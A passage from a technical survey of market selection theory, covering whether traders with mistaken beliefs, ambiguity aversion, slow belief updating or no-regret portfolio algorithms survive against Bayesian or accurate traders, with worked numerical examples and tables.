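An optimist invests an extra fraction ω/(γσ) of their wealth in the risky asset. This asset pays a premium of γσ² over the safe one, so they earn an extra ωσ on average. The larger position also makes their wealth more volatile, which lowers its long-run growth because, as Kelly explained, gains and losses multiply. The term ωσ + ω²/(2γ) in the saving channel is the extra return that the poor trader expects, rightly or wrongly, from their own portfolio. Expecting a higher return makes people save more if ψ is above 1, because saving seems more rewarding. If ψ is below 1, they save less, because they feel richer and would rather consume some of the gain now.

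The table shows the three channels, in percent per year, for a forecast error of half a percentage point, with σ at 3.6 percent and γ at 10. The separable rows use a ψ of 0.1 and the recursive rows use 1.5.

| Poor trader | Risk premium | Volatility | Saving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, separable | +0.50 | −0.06 | −0.54 | −0.10 |
| Optimist, recursive | +0.50 | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.74 |
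| Pessimist, separable | −0.50 | +0.04 | +0.36 | −0.10 |
| Pessimist, recursive | −0.50 | +0.04 | −0.20 | −0.66 |

With separable utility, optimists and pessimists fall behind the accurate trader at the same rate. The saving channel cancels everything except −ω²/(2γ), which is relative entropy divided by risk aversion, so only accuracy matters in the standard theorem when traders are equally patient. With the recursive preferences in the table, the optimist gains on the accurate trader, and the pessimist falls behind almost seven times as fast as with separable utility.

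### Coexistence and dominance

Let s = ψ − 1/γ, which is positive when people prefer uncertainty to resolve early. The three channels add up to

s(ωσ + ω²/(2γ)) − ω²/(2γ)

If the accurate trader is the poor one, the corresponding sum is

s(−ωσ + ω²/(2γ)) + ω²/(2γ)

Both traders survive if both sums are positive. The two sums add up to sω²/γ, so both can be positive only if s is positive. QuantEcon derives an equivalent condition and notes that it holds for errors of any size. If s is negative, both sums can be negative, and then either trader may end up with everything.

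With γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, which are typical values in financial economics, an optimist who overestimates growth by less than about 1.5 percentage points drives out the accurate trader. With any larger error, both traders survive. When the two disagree a great deal, whichever has little wealth thinks the prices set by the other are badly wrong and expects a high return from betting against them. That trader therefore saves more and can, in Borovička's phrase, "outsave" extinction.

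Pessimists do much worse. With the same preferences, a pessimist vanishes unless they underestimate growth by more than about 9 percentage points, which means expecting consumption to fall by 7 percent a year. A mildly pessimistic trader can drive out an accurate one only if s is negative, meaning that people prefer uncertainty to resolve late.

An elasticity above 1 makes coexistence easier but isn't necessary for it. If ψ is 0.8 and γ is still 10, an accurate trader and an optimist coexist when the optimist's error is between about 1.1 and 6 points. According to Borovička, the more optimistic trader always dominates if risk aversion is raised far enough, because traders bet less on their disagreement while the reward for holding risky assets rises. At very low risk aversion, luck determines which trader dominates, because a trader who has lost a lot chooses such a volatile portfolio that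 further large losses become more likely.

Borovička's results don't depend on how fast the economy grows. They hold even if total resources never vary randomly, as long as traders disagree about some other random event and can bet on it.

These conclusions don't apply directly to ambiguity aversion, because Borovička's traders differ only in their beliefs, whereas Guerdjikova and Sciubba's share the same beliefs and have different preferences. If ambiguity aversion only made a trader act on more pessimistic forecasts, recursive preferences of the usual kind would tend to speed up her exit. Guerdjikova and Sciubba's trader survives because the ambiguity itself raises the weight she gives to the future.

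### The link with ambiguity aversion

Huang and Liu, in *Smooth Ambiguity, Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, a poster at the American Finance Association's 2023 meeting, use preferences that include both kinds of model. They keep the formula for Uₜ but calculate Rₜ in two steps:

Rₜ = ( E over models [ (Eₜ[Uₜ₊₁^(1−γ) | model])^((1−η)/(1−γ)) ] )^(1/(1−η))

As before, the inner average is over outcomes within a model and the outer average is over the models. γ governs the inner average and η governs the outer one. If η = γ, the two averages merge into one and the formula is Epstein and Zin's. A trader with Epstein-Zin preferences is therefore a smooth-ambiguity trader who treats doubt about the model as ordinary risk. An ambiguity-averse trader has η greater than γ.

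Guerdjikova and Sciubba's traders correspond to the case where γ = 1/ψ and γ < 1. If φ is a power function or the logarithm, their condition on prudence amounts to η ≤ 1.

Li notes Maenhout's 2004 finding that a concern for model uncertainty can be observationally equivalent to recursive preferences. For instance, a multiplier trader with logarithmic utility and a correct best guess makes the same choices as a trader with recursive preferences, correct beliefs, ψ = 1 and γ = 1 + 1/(θ(1 − β)). Since ψ is 1, she saves the same fraction of her wealth as an equally patient expected-utility trader with logarithmic utility, so extra saving can't make up for her cautious portfolio.

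Suppose her γ is 10 and σ is again 3.6 percent. When she owns nearly everything, the expected-utility trader's wealth grows about 5 percent a year faster than hers. When she owns almost nothing, the gap is only 0.05 percent a year, and her relative wealth takes about 1,300 years to halve. She therefore soon holds a minority of the wealth, but her share then shrinks very slowly.

Huang and Liu studied an economy with long-run risk, in which growth has a persistent component that nobody observes. Two traders estimate it by Bayes' rule but disagree about how persistent it is. In their calibration, one trader correctly believes that 96 percent of a shock to this component remains after one period, and the other believes 94 percent does. With Epstein-Zin preferences and ψ above 1, the mistaken trader's share falls toward zero. Learning about the hidden component thus eliminates the coexistence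 that Borovička found. If both traders have smooth ambiguity preferences, both survive. The trader who expects shocks to last longer is then willing to pay the other to share the uncertainty about the hidden component.

This result comes from simulations of about 2,000 periods, so it is weaker evidence than a theorem about the limit. It also concerns two traders with the same kind of preferences, so it doesn't show that an ambiguity-averse trader can survive against an expected-utility trader. Huang and Liu matched an ambiguity-averse trader against an ambiguity-loving one. When both have the same beliefs, the ambiguity-loving trader dominates. The ambiguity-averse trader survives if she believes that shocks to growth fade sooner than they do, perhaps because this error makes her less cautious.

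The model with two ambiguity-averse traders also fits asset prices fairly well. Its stocks return 8.8 percentage points more than the safe asset, compared with 7.9 in the data and 5.3 in the version with Epstein-Zin preferences. If such traders persist, their caution could help explain prices without assuming that everyone has the same beliefs.

### How long selection takes

Yan's calibrations showed that selection is "excessively slow" when investors have the same preferences. With separable utility and σ at 3.6 percent, if a trader misjudges growth by half a percentage point, their consumption relative to an accurate trader's typically falls at a rate of ω²/(2γ) per year. It halves in about 72 years if γ is 1, 144 years if γ is 2 and 720 years if γ is 10.

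Even after a century, the mistaken trader has about a 24 percent chance of having gained on the accurate one through luck, whatever their risk aversion. A statistician choosing between the two forecasts with the same data would have the same chance of picking the wrong one. Both probabilities depend on the likelihood ratio, so distinguishing two forecasts takes about as long through market selection as through a statistical test.

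All of these figures assume that traders disagree about a single source of risk. In *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013) found that selection is much faster when there are many assets. In their calibration, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 percent loses almost 95 percent of their wealth in about 25 years.

The relative entropies of errors about independent risks add up. If a trader with logarithmic utility made the half-point error about each of 12 independent risks, each with a volatility of 3.6 percent, their consumption relative to an accurate trader's would also typically fall by about 95 percent in 25 years. Selection may therefore act slowly on opinions about the whole economy and quickly on people who bet on hundreds of separate shares.

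Li models an economy in which a disaster cuts dividends by 10 percent. One trader updates by Bayes' rule, while a "robust" trader, who fears that her model is wrong, overestimates the chance of disaster. Both have logarithmic utility and can trade only a stock and a bond. When the economy is in its bad state, the true chance of a disaster is about 0.12 per year. The robust trader puts it at 0.15, and at 0.20 for three years after each disaster. She therefore holds less stock than the other trader, so her share of wealth declines gradually in normal times and jumps when a disaster strikes.

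Li calibrated the model to US data, counting the Great Depression, the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic as three disasters in a century. The main evidence for the model is that it reproduces about 90 percent of the surge in trading in October 2008. Li did not test the predicted cycle in wealth against records of who gained and lost.

If traders can also buy insurance against disasters, their relative wealth under Li's formula follows the likelihood ratio of their beliefs. Suppose the economy stays in the bad state, where the true chance of disaster is 0.12, and the robust trader always puts it at 0.20. Her wealth relative to that of a trader who knows the true chance falls by about 8 percent each quiet year and is multiplied by 0.20/0.12 ≈ 1.67 in each disaster. One disaster makes up for 6.4 quiet years, but disasters come every 8.3 years on average, so her relative wealth declines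 in the long run.

Even after a century of this, the probability that she has gained on her rival is about 16 percent. To check that the robust trader isn't unreasonably pessimistic, Li calculates the detection error probability, which is the chance that a statistical test picks the wrong one of two models, and finds a similar figure of about 15 percent with 100 years of data. A trader with a worry that such a test can't rule out therefore won't reliably lose ground to her rival over the same period. And since the economy spends only two years in eleven in the bad state, 100 years of experience with it would take about 550 calendar years.

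In a second chapter, Li gave traders an infinite horizon and proved that traders with accurate beliefs still win if everyone has logarithmic utility and is equally patient. This holds whether or not disaster insurance is available. All traders then save the same fraction of their wealth, so nobody can make up for a bad portfolio by saving more. The robust trader's recoveries eventually fall short unless her beliefs become accurate.

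### Influence on prices after extinction

Traders who have almost no wealth left can still affect some prices. Kogan and colleagues define price influence by comparing the prices of claims on single states with those in an economy where everybody has the accurate trader's beliefs. The mistaken trader's influence depends on how much their share fluctuates, because these fluctuations change the other trader's consumption. If the other trader is risk averse enough, even tiny changes move prices. In one of their examples, where relative risk aversion grows at the right rate, the mistaken trader's share goes to zero but their influence on prices never ends. In other economies, a mistaken trader can survive without any long-run influence.

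If relative risk aversion is bounded, the mistaken trader loses both their wealth and their influence on these prices. But Kogan and colleagues add that some long-lived assets may still be mispriced. The price of such an asset averages over many possible futures, and rare ones in which the trader is rich again can keep affecting it.

Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, works this out for bonds that pay one unit of consumption at a distant date. An accurate and a mistaken trader have the same constant relative risk aversion, and the mistaken trader's forecast error can change over time. The mistaken trader's consumption share goes to zero if the squares of the errors add up without limit. But their weight in the price of a bond depends on the sum of the errors themselves, in which optimism and pessimism cancel out. With logarithmic utility,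 the ratio of the mistaken trader's weight to the accurate trader's is

(mistaken trader's consumption / accurate trader's consumption) × e^(−G)

where G is the total forecast error between now and the date when the bond pays, counting optimism as positive.

A permanent pessimist's G becomes increasingly negative, so their weight approaches one for very distant payments. The bond is most valuable if the economy has done badly by then, which the pessimist thinks is likely. Their forecasts therefore determine the limiting long-term interest rate, even as their consumption share goes to zero. If relative risk aversion is 2 and the pessimist underestimates growth by half a percentage point, that rate is one percentage point lower than it would be with accurate traders alone. A permanent optimist does not affect this limiting rate. If a trader alternates regularly between equal optimism and pessimism,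 their weight does not converge as the bond's maturity increases.

The effect is small at the maturities of actual bonds. In Majumdar's baseline case, a trader with 5 percent of consumption underestimates growth by 3.4 percentage points at first, and this pessimism slowly fades. The trader has a weight of 6.7 percent in the price of a 30-year bond and lowers its yield by 0.06 percentage points. If the error were a constant half a percentage point, the same trader's weight would reach half only in the price of bonds that mature in about 590 years. The effect would probably be smaller for a maxmin trader, because her effective beliefs become more accurate as she gets poorer.

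## Cautious updating when every model is wrong

A trader who learns from data usually chooses among a limited list of models. If the true process is not on the list, economists call the learning misspecified. Bayes' rule can then lead a trader to rely on one wrong model forever, and a trader who revises beliefs more slowly can drive the Bayesian out of the market.

### When data remove ambiguity

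Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, studied a person who has several probability distributions over the same finite list of models and updates each of them by Bayes' rule. The gap between the resulting forecasts measures the ambiguity the person perceives. It goes to zero if the data end up favoring one model, or a group of models that make the same forecasts, over the others, even if no model on the list is true.

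Suppose the person thinks the chance of drawing a white ball from an urn is either 1/3 or 2/3. One of their distributions gives the two models equal weight, and another gives a weight of 3/4 to 2/3. The forecast chances of white on the first draw are therefore 1/2 and 7/12. Each white ball doubles the odds in favor of 2/3, and each red ball halves them.

If the true chance is 3/5, white balls typically outnumber red ones by 20 after 100 draws, which multiplies the odds in favor of the 2/3 model by about a million. Both forecasts are then practically 2/3, so the person no longer perceives any ambiguity but is sure of a wrong model.

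If the true chance is 1/2, the two models are equally inaccurate. The lead of white over red balls follows a random walk that keeps returning to zero, and each time it does, the forecasts are 1/2 and 7/12 again. The ambiguity therefore keeps returning, but less and less often. The chance that the forecasts differ by more than one percentage point is about 38 percent after 100 draws and 4 percent after 10,000.

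Ambiguity also persists about events that never happen. Two models may give the same probability for a red ball but different probabilities for blue and green ones. If only red balls ever come up, the data can't distinguish between the models.

Exact ties are rare when the list is finite and the draws are independent. But Marinacci and Massari hesitate to conclude that ambiguity usually fades in practice. Economists have many models of stock returns, and no statistical test has singled out the best one. In the market that Guerdjikova and Sciubba studied, ambiguity can persist because a new distribution applies in each period.

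Once ambiguity has faded in this way, an ambiguity-averse trader relies on the same wrong model as a Bayesian expected-utility trader. Their survival then depends on whether another trader can forecast better.

### A slower way to update

Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, proved that somebody can, even with the same models and the same data. The setting is the standard complete market with bounded resources and equally patient traders. A Bayesian trades with a slow updater, who revises the weight on each model by the rule

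new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × Bayesian weight

where α is between 0 and 1. The Bayesian weight is what Bayes' rule would give, starting from the old weight. With α = 1 the rule is Bayes' rule, and a smaller α means slower revision. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people revise their beliefs too little in this way, and they usually count it as a bias.

Being cautious about revising beliefs is different from being averse to ambiguity. The slow updater has a single forecast at every date and maximizes expected utility, without considering a worst case or paying extra for insurance. They also foresee how they will update, so they never regret an earlier plan.

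Suppose a coin is fair, but both traders consider only two models, one with a 0.4 chance of heads and the other with a 0.7 chance. Both traders start with equal weights on the models, so their first forecast is 0.55. After one head, the Bayesian's forecast rises to 0.591. With α = 0.2, the slow updater's forecast rises to only 0.558.

Over time the Bayesian settles on 0.4, which is closer to the truth than 0.7. To see why the slow updater doesn't, suppose that nearly all the weight is already on 0.4. Under Bayes' rule, a head multiplies the small weight on 0.7 by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and a tail multiplies it by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.875, so it shrinks toward zero. For the slow updater the two factors are

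0.8 + 0.2 × 1.75 = 1.15 and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

and their product is 1.035. The weight on 0.7 therefore grows back whenever it gets very small. The slow updater keeps using both models, and their forecast stays mostly within about 0.05 of the truth.

The Bayesian eventually loses 0.0204 per period relative to someone who knows the coin is fair, the same as the trader in the earlier example who believed 0.6. The slow updater loses only about 0.0045. With logarithmic utility, the Bayesian's consumption halves relative to the slow updater's about every 44 periods.

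### What the theorems require

Massari's first theorem is that the slow updater never loses everything to a Bayesian with the same models, whatever sequence of states occurs. Let P_slow be the probability that the slow updater's forecasts gave to that sequence, Pₖ the probability under model k, and m the smallest initial weight on any model. The slow updater's weights are the ones Bayes' rule would produce if each model's forecast were first blended with the slow updater's own, in proportions α and 1 − α. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

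log P_slow ≥ log m + (1 − α) log P_slow + α log Pₖ

which rearranges to

log P_slow ≥ log Pₖ + (1/α) log m

This holds for every model, including the one that turns out best. The Bayesian's probability for the sequence is an average of the models' probabilities, so it can't exceed the best model's. The slow updater's probability is therefore always at least m^(1/α) times the Bayesian's.

In the coin example this floor is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. If the traders have logarithmic utility and start with equal consumption, the slow updater always consumes at least 1/32 as much as the Bayesian. With α = 0.05 the floor is about one millionth, so the slow updater technically survives but could consume almost nothing compared with the Bayesian.

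The floor is a worst case. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.4, so one of the models is right. Both traders learn which one, but the Bayesian learns faster. With α = 0.2, the slow updater's consumption typically settles at about 30 percent of the Bayesian's. Slow updating thus works like insurance against having only wrong models, with a limited loss of consumption when one is right.

For the Bayesian to vanish, Massari's theorem requires three things:

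- **The list leaves gaps.** Some mixture of the models must be able to forecast better than any single one. This is possible with any finite list, but not if the list already includes every mixture.
- **The truth lies in a gap.** In the example, the long-run frequency of heads must be between 0.4 and 0.7.
- **Updating is slow enough.** For a fair coin, α must be below 2/3. At that value the two factors above become 1.5 and 2/3, whose product is exactly 1.

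The closer the truth is to one of the models, the slower the updating has to be for the Bayesian to vanish. With α = 0.2, the Bayesian vanishes if the true chance is between about 0.43 and 0.67. If it is nearer to 0.4 or 0.7, the slow updater also settles on a single model, and both traders survive.

Massari thinks these conditions are common in investing, where people often combine a finite set of models of stock returns. The evidence for this is indirect. Bayesian methods of choosing a portfolio have a mixed record against simpler "robust" rules, a result that would make sense if all the models were wrong.

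### Could the Bayesian consider more models?

The Bayesian could try to fix this by adding all the mixtures to the list, so that it covers every chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.7. Massari replies that this Bayesian has an extra parameter to estimate, and therefore vanishes against the slow updater if one of the two original models is true.

But if the coin is fair, the remedy works. The Bayesian with the longer list of models learns the truth, while the slow updater's forecast keeps fluctuating around it, so the slow updater loses 0.0045 per period and vanishes. Massari's guarantee holds only against a Bayesian who considers the same models.

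Massari also argues that some models can't be mixed, such as a regression and a machine-learning algorithm. This argument is less convincing, because the slow updater's forecast is itself a weighted average of the models' forecasts, and a Bayesian could add such averages to the list. A better reply is that a Bayesian is certain that one of the listed models is true, so they see no reason to add more.

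In *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025), everyone uses Bayes' rule, but their models compete, and different wrong models spread or die out according to the payoffs they produce. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) compares Bayesian traders with algorithms designed for low regret, which don't require a list of models.

### Four learning rules compared

Massari's result might suggest that slow updating is the best response to having only wrong models. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023), in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, found that it depends on how the models are wrong and on who else is trading. They put four traders in one market:

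- **The Bayesian.**
- **The slow updater**, with α = 0.35.
- **The averager**, whose forecast is the average of a slow updater's most recent forecasts, for example the last 10.
- **The forgetful Bayesian**, who starts again from equal weights each period and updates only on the latest state.

There are two states, and all four traders consider the same two models. One model gives state 1 a probability of 0.3, and the other gives it 0.8. Both treat the periods as independent. In some simulations the periods are independent, but the true probability is neither 0.3 nor 0.8. In others the true probability depends on the previous state, which neither model allows for. All the traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility.

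| True chance of state 1 | Bayesian | Slow updater | Averager | Forgetful Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | vanishes | vanishes | dominates | vanishes |
| 0.25 | survives | survives | survives | vanishes |
| 0.15 after state 1, 0.75 after state 2 | vanishes | vanishes | dominates | vanishes |
| 0.75 after state 1, 0.15 after state 2 | vanishes | vanishes | vanishes | dominates |
| 0.35 after state 1, 0.2 after state 2 | survives | survives | survives | vanishes |

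When the true chance is always 0.6, the Bayesian settles on 0.8, loses about 0.105 per period and is the first to vanish. Even the forgetful Bayesian does better, losing about 0.034, because its forecast always mixes the two models (0.66 after state 1 and 0.41 after state 2). The slow updater outlasts both but loses to the averager, who smooths out the slow updater's fluctuations. Bottazzi and colleagues proved that such smoothing always helps if the true chance is constant and the forecasts keep fluctuating.

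They also proved that if the true chance is constant and lies between the two models' forecasts, a trader who updates slowly enough will forecast it as closely as desired. Such a trader drives out any rivals whose forecasts stay a fixed distance from the truth. Mixing the models can't help when the true chance is 0.25, which lies outside the range between them. The Bayesian, the slow updater and the averager then all settle on 0.3 and survive together.

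Smoothing is a disadvantage when states tend to persist. If the probability of state 1 is 0.75 after state 1 and 0.15 after state 2, a good forecast has to change quickly. The forgetful Bayesian's forecasts do, and this trader owns nearly all the wealth within 100 periods. These forecasts are still poor, with a loss of about 0.107 per period, but the Bayesian's loss is about 0.199. If states tend to alternate instead, reacting to the latest one is a mistake, and the averager wins after about 200 periods.

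In one region of the simulations, where the probability of state 1 is about 0.8 after state 1 and 0.6 after state 2, the slow updater is the most accurate of the four. So each rule except Bayes' rule is the best for some processes. Bayes' rule at most ties, because the slow updater is always at least as accurate as the Bayesian in the long run. These comparisons use one pair of models and a few values of α and of the averager's memory, so they show that rankings can change, but not which process is typical of real markets.

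Bottazzi and colleagues found a rule that always survives among equally patient traders, however wrong everyone's models are. A trader who follows it treats the other traders as the models and uses Bayes' rule to weight their forecasts by past accuracy. Like a Bayesian with the right model on the list, this imitator can fall behind the best forecaster only by a limited factor. But the imitator needs to know how everyone else forecasts, and prices still come to reflect the most accurate of the original rules.

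### Caution that depends on how well the models fit

None of these traders worries that all the models might be wrong. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studied a person who does, and whose worry grows when the models fit the data badly. The person repeatedly chooses an action a, sees the outcome and updates the weights μ(q) on the models q by Bayes' rule. Each action has the value

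V(a) = Σ_q μ(q) × min over p of { Eₚ[u(a)] + (1/λ) R(p‖q) }

For each model, this is the multiplier formula from the beginning, with θ = 1/λ. A higher λ means more concern that the model is wrong. The person averages over the models, so they are cautious only because all of the models may be wrong, not because they don't know which one is best.

The level of concern depends on the data. Lanzani compares the best model on the list with the best-fitting distribution from a much wider set, and calculates by how much the model's log-likelihood falls short. Dividing this shortfall by the number of periods t gives the average shortfall. In the long run, the person's attitude depends on how λ responds to it:

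- **Lenient:** λ becomes negligible compared with the average shortfall. The person blames bad luck for the poor fit and ends up maximizing expected utility under the best-fitting model.
- **Demanding:** λ becomes infinitely large compared with the average shortfall, for instance because the person divides the total shortfall by √t instead of t. They end up as a maxmin decision maker who considers every distribution that the models don't rule out completely.
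- **Proportional:** λ equals the average shortfall divided by a constant c. The person ends up with multiplier preferences and a steady level of concern.

These results apply if the person's choices settle down and no model correctly describes their consequences. If some model is correct about those consequences, the average shortfall goes to zero. If λ then also goes to zero, the person ends up maximizing expected utility.

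In one of Lanzani's examples, a person can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 1, and staying out pays nothing. The true chance of heads is 0.6, but the person considers only 0.4 and 0.9 possible. An expected-utility maximizer who uses Bayes' rule settles on 0.4, keeps betting on tails and loses 0.2 per bet on average.

A lenient person eventually does the same, while a demanding person stays out. For a proportional person, the average shortfall approaches the relative entropy of the 0.4 model, which is 0.081. Betting on tails then looks worse than staying out if λ is above 0.405, so the person stays out if c is less than 0.2.

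Lanzani argues for the proportional rule because, with a suitable c, it keeps the person's average payoff from ever falling much below what they could have guaranteed themselves, and brings it close to the best possible if one of the models is nearly right. In some decision problems, no lenient or demanding rule does both. The result assumes that the same model fits best whatever the person does, and the suitable c differs from problem to problem.

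A proportional person's choices need not settle down. Lanzani applies this to a central bank whose model leaves out the fact that aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. While policy is conservative, the model fits well, so the bank worries less that the model is wrong and tries an aggressive policy. The model then fits badly, so the bank worries more and goes back to the conservative policy.

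More concern that a model is wrong doesn't always lead to better decisions. In another example, a buyer doesn't realize that sellers who ask for more tend to have better goods, and so bids too little. The buyer notices that their model fits badly, but the resulting caution makes buying even less attractive.

Lanzani's model has no market, so it doesn't show who would survive in one. But this kind of caution can slow the losses of a trader with a wrong model. Suppose a coin is fair, there is no aggregate risk, and a rival who knows the odds owns nearly everything. An expected-utility trader with logarithmic utility who has come to believe that the probability of heads is 0.4 bets on tails, and the logarithm of his wealth falls by an average of 0.020 per period.

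A multiplier trader with the same utility and the same best guess also bets on tails, so the worst case for her is that heads is more likely than she thinks. If her distrust makes her choose her portfolio like someone with relative risk aversion of 2, her effective probability of heads is about 0.45. She then loses only 0.005 per period, and her wealth lasts about four times as long.

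## Bayesian traders against learning algorithms that assume no model

A trader can also learn to invest without any list of models. Computer scientists have designed algorithms that adjust a portfolio after each period, with a performance guarantee that holds for any sequence of states. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, by David Easley, Yoav Kolumbus and Éva Tardos, puts traders who use such algorithms in a market with Bayesians. A Bayesian with a finite list of models drives these traders out if the list includes the true model, but they drive the Bayesian out if it doesn't, even if one of its models is close to the true one.

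### Regret

The algorithms are designed to keep regret low. A trader's regret is how much less its log wealth has grown in total than it would have under the best fixed investment rule in hindsight. A fixed rule puts the same fractions of wealth on the same claims every period.

Suppose a coin lands heads 55 times in 100 tosses. The best fixed rule, which nobody could have picked in advance, was to put 55 percent on heads each time. A trader who always split the money evenly has a regret of

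55 log(0.55/0.5) + 45 log(0.45/0.5) ≈ 0.50

and so ends up with e^(−0.50), or about 61 percent, of the wealth that the best rule would have produced. Prices drop out of the calculation because they are the same for both.

Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the best rule in hindsight also fits chance variation in the outcomes. Easley and colleagues show that this trader's expected regret stays bounded and approaches (S − 1)/2 with S states, or one half for a coin toss.

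Following a fixed rule takes constant trading, so it is a harder standard to meet than it may sound. Francesco Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives the example of two stocks, one whose price never changes and another whose price halves and doubles on alternate days. Someone who buys both and holds them gains nothing over any even number of days, while someone who restores an even split every morning gains 12.5 percent every two days.

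### How to invest without a model

In 1991 Thomas Cover proposed a method called the universal portfolio. It works as if a trader divided their money among a huge number of managers, each following a different fixed rule, so that together they cover every possible rule. The trader never moves money between managers, but those whose rules suit the data grow richer, so the overall portfolio shifts toward those rules. Because many managers have rules close to the best one, the trader's total wealth falls behind the best rule only slowly.

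The trader doesn't need any actual managers, because the resulting portfolio often has a simple formula. With two states, one way of dividing the money at the start leads to the rule that *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information* (2021) describes as "add-1/2":

fraction on heads = (heads so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1)

The trader splits the money evenly at first, puts 75 percent on heads after a single head, and puts 68 percent on heads after seven heads in ten tosses. After T periods their regret is at most about ½ log(πT) for any sequence of tosses. They therefore have at least 1/18 of the best fixed rule's wealth after 100 periods, and at least 1/177 after 10,000.

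The same method works with more states. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (Ryu and Wornell, 2024) applies it to a race with any number of horses, which has the same structure as a market with one claim for each state. With S states, regret grows like ((S − 1)/2) log T.

Regret divided by T then goes to zero. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) points out that any algorithm with this property matches the long-run growth rate of the best fixed rule. Computer scientists call such algorithms "no-regret", although the total regret usually keeps growing.

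An algorithm that assumes no model can still make the same trades as a Bayesian. If the trader gives every manager the same amount, the formula becomes (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), which leads to exactly the same trades as a Bayesian who starts out treating every chance of heads as equally likely. The usual argument for the Bayesian assumes that the coin has some fixed chance of heads, while the bound on regret holds even if an enemy picks each outcome to hurt the trader. In the comparisons below, "Bayesian" means a trader with a finite list of models.

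### From regret to survival

In the market that Easley and colleagues study, all traders reinvest the same fraction of their wealth and differ only in how they divide it among the claims. Traders n and m have regrets Rₙ and Rₘ, which both measure the shortfall from the same fixed rule. When we compare the two traders, that rule cancels out:

wealth of n / wealth of m = (initial ratio) × e^(Rₘ − Rₙ)

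This identity holds at every date and for any way of investing, and the theorem follows directly from it. A trader vanishes if their regret exceeds a competitor's by an amount that grows without limit, and survives only if their regret stays within a constant of every competitor's.

Survival here strictly means that the trader's share stays above some positive floor. In the earlier example, the coin is fair and the two traders put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Neither trader survives or vanishes in this sense, because the difference between their regrets fluctuates without limit in both directions.

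A trader who repeatedly bets nothing on some possible state also vanishes, because that state will eventually occur in a period when the trader has bet nothing on it. Algorithms that bet everything on a single claim each period therefore do not survive.

A Bayesian trader who includes the true model among the candidates meets the condition for survival, because their wealth never falls below a fixed fraction of the wealth of a trader who knew the odds from the start. If the true model has an initial weight of one quarter, the Bayesian always has at least a quarter of the wealth of an informed trader who started equally rich. The Bayesian's regret therefore never exceeds the informed trader's by more than log 4 ≈ 1.39.

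The no-regret learner does worse. Suppose the coin is fair and a trader who uses the add-½ rule competes with one who knows the odds. If they start with equal wealth, the learner typically has 8 percent as much as the informed trader after 100 periods, 0.8 percent after 10,000 and 0.08 percent after a million. The learner vanishes, but slowly, because the ratio falls only in proportion to 1/√T. A trader who always believes that the chance of heads is 0.6 has regret that grows in proportion to T, so their wealth relative to the informed trader's shrinks exponentially, to about 10⁻⁸⁹ after 10,000 periods.

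Polynomial decline can be fast when there are many states. Making the horizon ten times as long cuts the learner's relative wealth by a factor of about 3 with two states and about 30,000 with ten. Simpler no-regret algorithms guarantee only that regret grows no faster than some multiple of √T. A trader whose regret actually exceeded a competitor's by √T would have e⁻¹⁰⁰ times that competitor's wealth after 10,000 periods, even though both traders' wealth would grow at the same rate in the long run.

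Constant factors also matter, because a trader whose regret is 2 log T vanishes against one whose regret is log T. But a better worst-case guarantee doesn't always mean lower regret in practice. In the worst case, the add-1 rule has about twice the regret of the add-½ rule. If the coin is fair, though, the add-1 trader ends up about 57 percent richer than the add-½ trader. In that case both survive if nobody better informed is in the market.

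### When the Bayesian is slightly wrong

A Bayesian trader whose set of models excludes the true one settles on a wrong model, so their regret grows linearly in T and they vanish against any no-regret learner. This holds however close the wrong model is to the truth, but a small error can take a very long time to noticeably reduce the trader's share of wealth.

Easley and colleagues estimate how long such a trader can keep half the market. If the trader's probability is off by ε, the loss per period is at least 2ε². The expected survival time is at most of order 1/ε² against a competitor with constant regret, 1/ε³ against one with logarithmic regret, and 1/ε⁴ against one whose regret grows like √T. The table gives typical times for a fair coin when everyone starts with equal wealth and the mistaken trader has already settled on a probability of 0.6 or 0.51.

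| Competitor | Belief 0.6 | Belief 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with three equally weighted models, one of them true | about 50 periods | about 5,500 |
| Learner using the add-½ rule | about 130 | about 27,000 |
| Learner who falls √T behind an informed trader | about 2,400 | about 25 million |

The bound for logarithmic regret is looser than necessary. Cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the time in the second row by about 200, not 1,000.

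A Bayesian trader can also fail when the true model is among those they consider. Suppose the trader considers the true model and one wrong model, but makes errors when updating. In each period, they are equally likely to give a little too much weight to the new observation and too little to their previous beliefs, or the reverse. The errors cancel on average, but Easley and colleagues prove that the trader never settles on the true model and has linear regret.

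The errors multiply, so old evidence loses weight and the trader never becomes permanently sure of anything. If the error is 10 percent, one error in each direction multiplies the weight of old evidence by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99.

This is often less damaging than the theorem makes it sound. If the coin is fair and the wrong model says 0.6, a trader with 10 percent errors favors the wrong model in about one period in 25 and loses roughly 0.0007 per period. A trader with 1 percent errors favors it in fewer than one period in a trillion. Their regret is still linear, but it would be too small to notice over the lifetime of any real market.

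### What the simulations show

Easley and colleagues simulated a market in which state 1 has a probability of 0.7. The Bayesian trader considers three models, which give state 1 probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The competitor uses an algorithm called UCB, which acts on one model at a time and favors models that have earned the most or that it has seldom tried. Over a million periods, the competitor ended up with almost all the wealth, but during the first 10,000 the Bayesian held at least half of it about half the time.

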